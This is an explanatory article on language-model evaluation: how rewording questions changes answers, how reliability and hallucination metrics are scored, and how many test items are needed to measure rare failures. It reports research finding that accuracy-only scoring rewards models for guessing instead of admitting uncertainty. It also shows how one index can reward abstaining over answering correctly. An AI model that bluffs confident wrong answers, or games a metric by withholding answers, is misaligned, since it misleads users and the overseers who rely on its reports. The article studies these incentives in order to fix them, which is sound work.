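A reliability curve shows, for each threshold from 0 to 1, the share of questions on which the model's success probability is at least that high. The left end, just above 0, is the share of questions the model gets right in at least one wording. The right end is the share it gets right in every wording, which Faghih and colleagues call the reliable share. The area under the curve equals the mean success probability.

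The all-or-nothing model's curve is a flat line at 0.5. The coin-flip model's curve stays at 1 up to a threshold of 0.5 and then drops to 0. The areas under the two curves are equal, and the curves cross once.

Faghih and colleagues prove that if two models have the same mean and their curves cross once, the model whose curve is higher at the right end does at least as well on Reliable@k for every k, and no better on Access@k for any k. Requiring several successes in a row hurts middling probabilities most. The chance of five successes in a row is 0.03 when p is 0.5, but 0.59 when p is 0.9 and 1 when p is 1. Retrying also helps middling probabilities most. With five tries, the chance of at least one correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.97, but it stays at zero for a question the model never gets right. A model with more of its questions in the middle therefore benefits from retries but does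 worse when every answer has to be right.

On BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, GPT-5.4-mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal means. But GPT-5.4-mini led by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 and trailed by 6.8 on Access@5. On the questions it could answer at all, Qwen-3 1.7B needed an average of 1.92 attempts per success, compared with 1.50 for GPT-5.4-mini.

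### How often the wording decides the outcome

The table gives the median over all models for each test, in percent. Each column's median is calculated separately, so subtracting one column from another does not give the exact median difference.

| Test | Accuracy on original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Outcome depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
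| MMLU (academic subjects) | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 23.6 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

The SimpleQA figure is only 6% because the typical model failed nearly every question in every wording, so it doesn't indicate stability. Of the few questions the model got right at least once, roughly nine in ten depended on the wording (6.0 out of 6.5). The same rough calculation gives seven in ten for TruthfulQA and one in five for GSM8K. For one model, the outcome depended on the wording for 27.5% of SimpleQA questions.

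A model's result on the original wording of a question can also be unrepresentative. On a median of 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions, it was the opposite of the model's result on most wordings. These mismatches occurred in both directions, so they largely cancel out in a model's average, but they could mislead a developer who studies individual errors.

### Models with nearly equal scores

Accuracy remains a good guide to which of two very different models is more dependable. On each test, accuracy and the reliable share put more than nine in ten pairs of models in the same order (rank correlations, measured by Kendall's tau, were 0.83 to 0.93).

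Most of the disagreement between Access@5 and Reliable@5 is over models with similar means. In 118 pairs, the models' mean success probabilities were within two points of each other, and the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of these pairs. Reversals are frequent among near-tied models partly because of arithmetic. For any model, Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to exactly twice the mean, so when two models have the same mean, a model that leads on one measure must trail by the same amount on the other. The link is looser with five attempts.

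In 11 of the 118 pairs, each model led the other by at least two points on one measure, and in eight of those pairs both leads were statistically significant. The largest such case was on MMLU, where LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of LLaMA-3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

Faghih and colleagues also compared 164 pairs of models whose accuracies were within three points of each other. In 40 pairs (24%), the more accurate model had the lower reliable share, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording. The difference was significant in 16 of those pairs. The median gap was 1.4 points in accuracy and 3.8 points in reliable share. So a buyer who picks one model over another because it scores a point higher is ignoring a difference in reliability that is probably larger.

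### Rewording compared with asking again

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so some of this variation might not come from wording. To separate the two effects, Faghih and colleagues gave four models about 400 questions from three tests, each in seven wordings, and collected five answers to every wording with the usual randomness switched on.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, a model's answers varied between correct and incorrect more often when a question was reworded than when it was repeated in the same words. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for reworded questions and 6.6% for repeated ones. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model answered only about 1% of questions correctly.

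Asking a question once in each of five wordings, instead of five times in one wording, raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Tests that repeat the same prompt, as many tests of AI agents do, may therefore make a model look more dependable than it is for people who each phrase the request differently.

Some noise remains even when a model always picks the most likely token, because the software that runs it does not give perfectly repeatable results. When the researchers reran four models on all 902 GSM8K questions with identical settings, 1.2% to 2.3% of individual results changed. Each question has several wordings, so the estimated success probability changed more often, on 5.5% to 11.6% of questions.

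### Reasoning before answering

Qwen3 models have a native thinking mode, in which they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. On MMLU, switching it on lowered average accuracy across six model sizes from 70.1% to 67.1% and the reliable share from 51.6% to 40.6%. The share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording rose from 86.3% to 89.5%. Qwen3-8B became 6.2 points more accurate even though its reliable share fell by 4.4 points.

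The average reliable share rose on the other four tests: from 13.7% to 23.9% on TruthfulQA, from 65.7% to 77.2% on MATH-500, from 70.5% to 78.3% on GSM8K and from 51.4% to 55.2% on BFCL. The MMLU result therefore does not show that reasoning makes models unreliable in general. Scoring may explain part of that result, because the grading program has to extract the chosen option from the model's text and could miss a correct choice at the end of a long or unfinished chain of reasoning.

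### Stable averages and unstable answers

The same group at the University of Maryland had published a related study in July, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They gave 13 models paraphrased questions from four of the six tests. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, and never by more than 7.3, but accuracy on individual questions was much less stable.

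Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% on TruthfulQA, both on the original wordings and when the most common result across wordings counted as the model's answer. But the two methods gave different results on 23.1% of the 385 questions. The study graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The published flip rates imply that 22 questions went from correct to not correct and 22 went the other way, which left accuracy unchanged. These were about half of the changes, and the rest were switches between a wrong answer and "I don't know".

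The July study also shows that stronger models' accuracy can depend heavily on wording when the questions are hard enough. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording, 49.2% in at least one wording and 25.0% in all of them. For about a third of the questions it answered correctly in the original wording, it gave a wrong answer or declined to answer in at least one other wording.

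Faghih and colleagues interpret a correct answer to any one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge but does not always retrieve it. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when there are thousands of possible answers, but this argument is weaker when only a few answers are plausible. A model that guesses at random among ten answers, independently for each of nine wordings, will be right at least once 61% of the time.

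They also tried to recover this knowledge by having models paraphrase a question several times before answering it. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but several also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. GPT-4.1 did better. Its correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong ones.

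Older models also kept nearly the same average accuracy while their individual answers changed. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) changed the prompts around multiple-choice questions, for example by shuffling the options. On Med-HALT, a medical test, accuracy varied by less than half a point, but the chosen option changed on more than half of the questions. Since several of the models were only about 28% to 29% accurate, they must often have switched from one wrong option to another.

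Ganesh and colleagues use this to separate errors that change with the prompt from errors that stay the same. A user can discover the first kind by rewording the question, but needs an outside source to discover the second. Most errors on Med-HALT changed with the prompt, while most on TruthfulQA stayed the same, which fits a test built around popular misconceptions.

### Faulty rewordings and rigid scoring

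A measure that requires success in every wording is very sensitive to mistakes in the test. In the October study, human annotators disagreed with the filtering of GSM8K rewordings 2.3% of the time. If each disagreement marks a faulty rewording, and these errors are spread at random, about 13% of questions with six rewordings would have at least one faulty rewording. That could account for much of the 19.7% of GSM8K questions where the typical model's success depended on the wording. The true effect is probably smaller, because a slightly altered question often has the same answer.

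The July study tested this by adding GPT-5 as a second judge of the GSM8K rewordings. GPT-4.1-mini's usual result on the rewordings then differed from its result on the original question for 1.4% of questions, down from 2.7%. For GPT-3.5, the share stayed at about 13%. Faulty rewordings therefore seem to matter most for strong models, which make few mistakes of their own.

Rigid scoring can also exaggerate the effect of wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. On one science test, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the instructions was 28 percentage points when a conventional automatic method scored the answers, but 0.5 points when an AI judge did. The conventional method had often failed to recognize correct answers in an unexpected form.

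Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of scoring. Their human grading supports this for average accuracy but also shows some real instability in individual answers. GPT-4.1-mini's correctness changed with the instructions on 12% of 50 SimpleQA questions. In the July study, which reworded the questions themselves, the same model's figure was 14%. Gemma-2's correctness changed on 48% of 50 harder science questions.

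### More wordings and newer models

The reliable share also falls as researchers try more wordings. If a model has an independent 97% chance of answering each wording correctly, it gets all of seven wordings right 81% of the time, but all of twenty only 54% of the time. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used about 20 rewordings per problem on average. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, answered 93.4% of GSM8K problems correctly in the original wording, but only 38.2% correctly in every wording. Five rewordings revealed 74% of the problems where success depended on wording, and ten revealed 93%, so studies that try only a few wordings miss some unstable questions.

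However, these rewordings were looser than those in the Maryland studies. Some recast a problem as computer code or set it in a farmer's or a detective's world, and no human checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while the reverse is often true of weak models. A ceiling effect explains much of this, since a model that gets 95% of the problems right can gain at most five percentage points.

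Most of the models in each of these comparisons are small or older, so the exact rates may not apply to the best current systems. Larger models tended to be more consistent. Averaged over ten steps up in model size on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 94.6% and the reliable share rose from 67.7% to 81.0%.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two more capable models on six multiple-choice tests. For each test, they took the largest drop in accuracy that any of three kinds of paraphrase caused. Averaged over the six tests, this drop was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typos and similar changes to individual words lowered accuracy more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

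Many individual answers can also change even when average accuracy barely drops. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adding irrelevant statements to logic problems turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's results from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its accuracy hardly changed. Fully rewriting the premises lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 11.2 points more than reordering them did.

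## Wrong answers versus "I don't know"

When rewording TruthfulQA questions changed Qwen-3 1.7B's results, about half of the changes were switches between a wrong answer and "I don't know". These switches did not affect accuracy, which scores both as 0. But they matter to users, because a confident wrong answer can mislead them, while an abstention ("I don't know") gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

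Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Model X answers all of them, and model Y abstains on 40.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Right minus wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 | 100% |
| Y | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55% | 50 | 11% |

X's accuracy is five points higher than Y's, but Y leads by 30 points when each error subtracts one point. The last column shows the share of items not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. This is 40 out of 40 for X and 5 out of 45 for Y. It is easy to confuse with the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which is 40% for X and 8% for Y (5 of the 60 answers it gave).

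### AA-Omniscience

The best-known test that separates errors from abstentions comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tightened or dropped ambiguous ones, and removed those that were too easy for current models. For example, it changed a vague question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law to one about a Privy Council case from 2020.

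Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much an error costs. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers in those four groups,

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

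index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index, which the company now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A model that abstained on every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth of the 36 models at launch. The model that abstained most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

The grading is strict and treats small errors the same as large ones. The grader is instructed to mark "1.5" incorrect when the right software version is "1.5.0", just as it would mark an answer that places a farm in the wrong county. An answer that admits ignorance and then offers two possible names counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right.

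At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but third on the index. In September, it ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy. The latest results, from December, are in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy.

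| Model | Published | Accuracy | Wrong answers, % of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
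| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Some entries can be calculated from the others. Accuracy minus the net score gives the share of wrong answers. Dividing that by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the hallucination rate. Because the published figures are rounded, Claude Fable 5.2's rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier, yet it gives far fewer wrong answers, even though the questions were harder. A model's hallucination rate can rise because the model has learned more. If model Y learned the answers to 20 of the questions it used to abstain on, it would have 75 right answers, 5 wrong answers and 20 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 11% to 20%, although it would give no more wrong answers than before.

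A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. In September the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The leading models differ widely. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. On the December leaderboard, Argon is still at 4%, and Carbon at medium effort is also at 4%.

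Argon's caution comes with lower accuracy. The three best net scores in December (67, 65 and 64) all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2, so Argon's can't be above 64. Since Argon's hallucination rate is 4%, its accuracy can be at most about 66%, which is at least 13 points below Claude Fable 5.2's. This gap is little evidence of whether caution always lowers accuracy, since the models also know different things. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

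None of these rates applies directly to everyday chat. The test uses questions chosen to be hard for models, and users don't normally remind a chatbot that it may decline to answer.

### Several tests in one score

Averaging across tests also hides differences. The headline score of Google's FACTS suite averages four tests, which cover answering from memory, searching the web, keeping to a supplied document and answering questions about images. Suppose one model scores 90% on memory, 80% on search, 60% on documents and 30% on images, while another scores 65% on all four. Both have a headline score of 65%, but the first model fails twice as often on questions like those in the image test (70% against 35%). For someone who never uploads an image, only the other three tests are relevant, and the first model leads on those by 77% to 65%.

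The tests also differ in what counts as a right answer, so a one-point gain means something different on each, even though every test makes up a quarter of the total.

Model rankings on AA-Omniscience differ by subject. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but seventh in science.

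Combining accuracy with the hallucination rate can create perverse incentives. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its overall index of model ability gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate 5%. If Claude Fable 5.2's results are taken as 79 right, 12 wrong and 9 partial or abstained, correcting one of the wrong answers would add 0.21 points to the index, while abstaining on that question would add 0.24. Replacing an abstention with a right answer would lower the index by 0.04 points, because the 12 errors would then make up a larger share of the questions the model didn't get right. The net score doesn't have this problem, since a right answer always adds a point.

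### Why guessing pays

Most tests give no credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that this is one reason models keep making things up. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), makes the same argument.

If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, which is more than the 0 for abstaining, however small p is. Developers use such scores to choose training data, training methods and which version of a model to release, so they end up favouring models that guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations used on influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

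The main example uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it made more than three times as many errors.

When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it was still abstaining. GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

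A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A guess with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set t = L / (1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence needed to answer (t) | Penalty per error (L) | Model X | Model Y |
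|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 75% | 3 | −60 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | −300 | 10 |

X and Y tie when 60 − 40L = 55 − 5L, so L = 1/7. Y is the better choice if an error does more than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. Giving a credit of t for abstaining and 0 for an error ranks models the same way as penalizing errors.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea from human exams. Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and say "I don't know" when the penalty is large. Testing it with several different penalties shows whether it does this. They did not test whether companies would train their models differently if leaderboards adopted such rules.

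### Facts seen once in training

Scoring may explain why models keep guessing, but Kalai and colleagues also have an account of why false answers arise in the first place. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. Their result says that, with probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

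Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that give a fact appearing only once, and m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text. A model with a small δ is calibrated in this narrow sense, but its stated confidence may not match how often it is right.

The reasoning rests on an estimate devised by Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of training examples on birthdays concern people mentioned once, then about 20% of new requests will concern someone whose birthday never appeared. The training text doesn't help with these birthdays, but a model that imitates the text will still produce a date, which will be right about once in 365 tries.

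Kalai and colleagues summarize this as an error rate of at least 20% on birthdays, but the other terms matter unless the training set is very large. With δ at zero, the minimum is only about 8% for a million training examples and 19% for a billion.

The result needs several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- Each right answer is arbitrary, so no pattern could help a model work it out.
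- There is one way to write each fact.
- Questions come up as often in use as they did in training.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training data contain mistakes or when facts can be written in several ways. Real facts often have patterns, though, and a model that uses them may do better than the formula allows. The theorem also sets only a minimum error rate. Models seldom make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times in training text, but they often invent book and article references, even though most real publications are also mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model represents the information poorly.

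In an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala (2024), a "fact" was anything that could appear in the kind of document the model was trained on, with no separate definition of truth (*Innovation*, 2026). Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The newer version assumes a set of valid answers that includes "I don't know."

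A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match its training text very poorly. δ would be large, and the formula would no longer imply any errors. Later stages of training can move a model toward this behavior, which is why OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, calls hallucinations avoidable even though some questions will always be unanswerable.

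### What abstention costs

Declining to answer also loses right answers. Kalai and colleagues measured this on SimpleQA by having a model answer each question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Penalty at which the check breaks even |
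|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.3 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But it removed two to four wrong answers for every right one lost. That is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good. In a quiz with no penalty for wrong guesses, the check would only lower the score.

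With the scoring rule stated in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. For the zero penalty, the researchers changed the procedure to have the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain, so that gain shows only the value of a second attempt. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

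Abstaining is sometimes harmful, and scoring it as 0 is then too generous. In NOHARM, the test of medical advice, giving no advice carried a greater risk of severe harm than following the advice of any of the systems. Abstaining does much more harm when the user has nobody else to ask than when they can look the answer up in a minute.

The harm from an error varies just as much. Kalai and colleagues contrast making up what an acronym stands for with giving a false weight limit for an elevator. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than no penalty but wrong for many uses. Jackson and colleagues themselves suggest that a future version could deduct half a point, which would lower the threshold to 33%.

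The size of the penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience, while Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%. Gemini therefore got about 40% of all questions wrong and Claude about 33%. Gemini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.5 points, and Claude scores higher if it is more.

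Stating the penalty for wrong answers in a test question makes clear how sure a model should be before answering, but people rarely give a chatbot that information, so in ordinary use it has to estimate the stakes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstentions leaves out useful hedged answers such as "I would guess".

Readers can apply their own penalty if a test publishes both accuracy (A) and hallucination rate (H), written as fractions:

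score per question = A − L × H × (1 − A)

For Claude Fable 5.2 this is 0.79 − 0.12L. If Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy were 66%, its upper limit, Argon would score higher when the penalty for an error is more than about 1.2 times the value of a right answer. If its accuracy were 50%, the penalty would have to be more than about three times that value.

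## How many questions it takes to measure rare failures

Every score in the earlier sections comes from a limited number of questions, and a different set of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that researchers could have used. The score then estimates the model's average over the whole pool, and the standard error measures how precise the estimate is. For n right-or-wrong questions and an accuracy p,

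standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

If researchers drew many sets of questions and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true average. A model that gets 91 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so its interval runs from 85% to 97%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions. For graded scores, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions.

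These formulas assume that questions are independent, but in many tests they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. After allowing for this, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points for one model, three times the 0.44 that the simple formula gives. The 9,622 questions therefore give about the same precision as 1,040 independent ones.

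Asking each question several times reduces the error that comes from randomness in the answers, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking every question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

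A comparison between two models is more precise when both answer the same questions, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. Suppose two models score 91% and 93% on 1,000 questions each. If each model answered a different set, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.4 to 4.4 points, so the second model might not be better. If both answered the same set and their scores had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the interval would run from 0.3 to 3.7 points.

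Much smaller tests can separate only models whose scores are far apart. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, checked whether a small selection of questions ranked two models in the same order as the full test at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, no selection method met that threshold for models 3.5 points apart. Separating fairly similar models often took 250 questions, and at that size a random selection did about as well as the specialised methods.

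### Fifty right answers out of fifty

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation is poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

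That figure is an average over models of every accuracy from 0 to 100%, and the problem is much worse for models near 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 99% gets all of 100 questions right about 37% of the time. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval that contains only 100%, so the interval includes the true 99% in only about 63% of tests. These percentages are nearly the same for a model with 99.9% accuracy on 1,000 questions, because both tests have one expected failure. Even a thousand questions may therefore be too few for a nearly perfect model.

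Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval includes every accuracy that would make the observed result unsurprising. Its ends are

[ p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. When every answer is right, the lower end simplifies to n / (n + z²), which for 50 questions is 50 / 53.84, or 92.9%. The other alternative is a Bayesian interval. It starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely and updates this with the test results.

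| Method | 95% interval after 50 right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 92.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 93.0% to 99.95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 92.9% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval, an older exact method, generally too wide, but here it hardly differs from the Wilson interval. By all three usable methods, a model with a perfect score on 50 questions could still fail about one time in 14.

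### Failures too rare to show up

If a model has a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n trials without a failure, which is about 3/n. A model with no failures in 300 trials could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%.

Estimating a rare failure rate takes far more trials than ruling one out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, consider a model with "five nines", or 99.999% accuracy, which fails once in 100,000 questions. The standard error is approximately √(p/n), so bringing it down to one in a million takes

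n = p / (standard error)² = 10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁶)² = 10⁷

or ten million questions. About 100 of them would be failures. The 95% interval would still run from about 0.8 to 1.2 failures per 100,000.

| True failure rate | Chance of any failure in 300 trials | Failure-free trials needed to rule it out | Trials for a standard error of one tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 | 10,000 |
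| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 10 million |

Checking answers is often the main expense. Min and colleagues paid human graders about $4 per biography, and at that price 300,000 would cost $1.2 million. Researchers can't save money by running the same 300 questions 1,000 times each, because they would learn nothing about failures on other questions.

Differences in reliability matter when a system has many users. In a million queries, a model with 99.9% accuracy fails 1,000 times and one with 99.999% accuracy fails ten times. A 300-question test would usually show no failures for either.

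### Searching where failures concentrate

Kim and colleagues reduce the number of questions by searching for the inputs that cause most of the failures. They took nine templates for school mathematics problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They then tested three small models, taking a majority vote over several answers to each question. They counted a failure when the vote was wrong or tied.

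In some templates, most failures involved a single value. On a problem about mixing teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the ratio had one cup of water, which the model tended to convert needlessly into 16 teaspoons. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b (with low reasoning effort) came when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. On another template, questions with the value 35 made up 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures, and the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

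To find such values, Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. They begin by drawing all names and numbers with equal probability and recording which questions the model fails. They make the values in the failed questions somewhat more likely, draw again, and repeat this for ten rounds. The final sample contains far too many failures, so they correct for it by giving each failure a weight:

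weight = probability of the question in the original draw / probability in the adjusted draw

Suppose 1% of questions contain the number 35, and a model fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Its failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary questions would contain about one failure. If we instead choose the 1,000 questions so that half contain 35, there are about 50 failures. We weight each failure by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 to correct for the oversampling, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%. Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 questions for the same precision.

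The actual savings varied from none to 156-fold, and most were more than twofold. The largest was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the template with the 35 × 43 problem, using a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four answers, the saving on that template almost disappeared. Voting removes scattered mistakes and leaves those a model makes consistently, which are easier to find. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well without voting, and most users see only one answer.

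The estimates distinguished models that an ordinary test would rate as equal. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 0.033% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. At those rates, each would average less than one failure in a test of 1,000 questions.

Kim and colleagues could check their estimates against a nearly exact failure rate because they had already collected 16 to 40 answers to each version of every question. Someone using the method on a new task would not have that check. If the search misses a second group of failures, the estimate may be too low and its interval misleadingly narrow. In the example above, a failure on a question without the number 35 would count 99 times as much as a failure on a question with it, so the result could depend on whether the sample happened to include one or two of these heavily weighted failures.

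The method also needs a template with values to vary and a way to compute each correct answer automatically. Factual questions about history or medicine rarely have either. Researchers could vary the subject of a question, but they would need a checked answer for every new subject. Even if the method cut ten million questions by a factor of 156, about 64,000 would still need checked answers.

### The worst 5% of 200 answers

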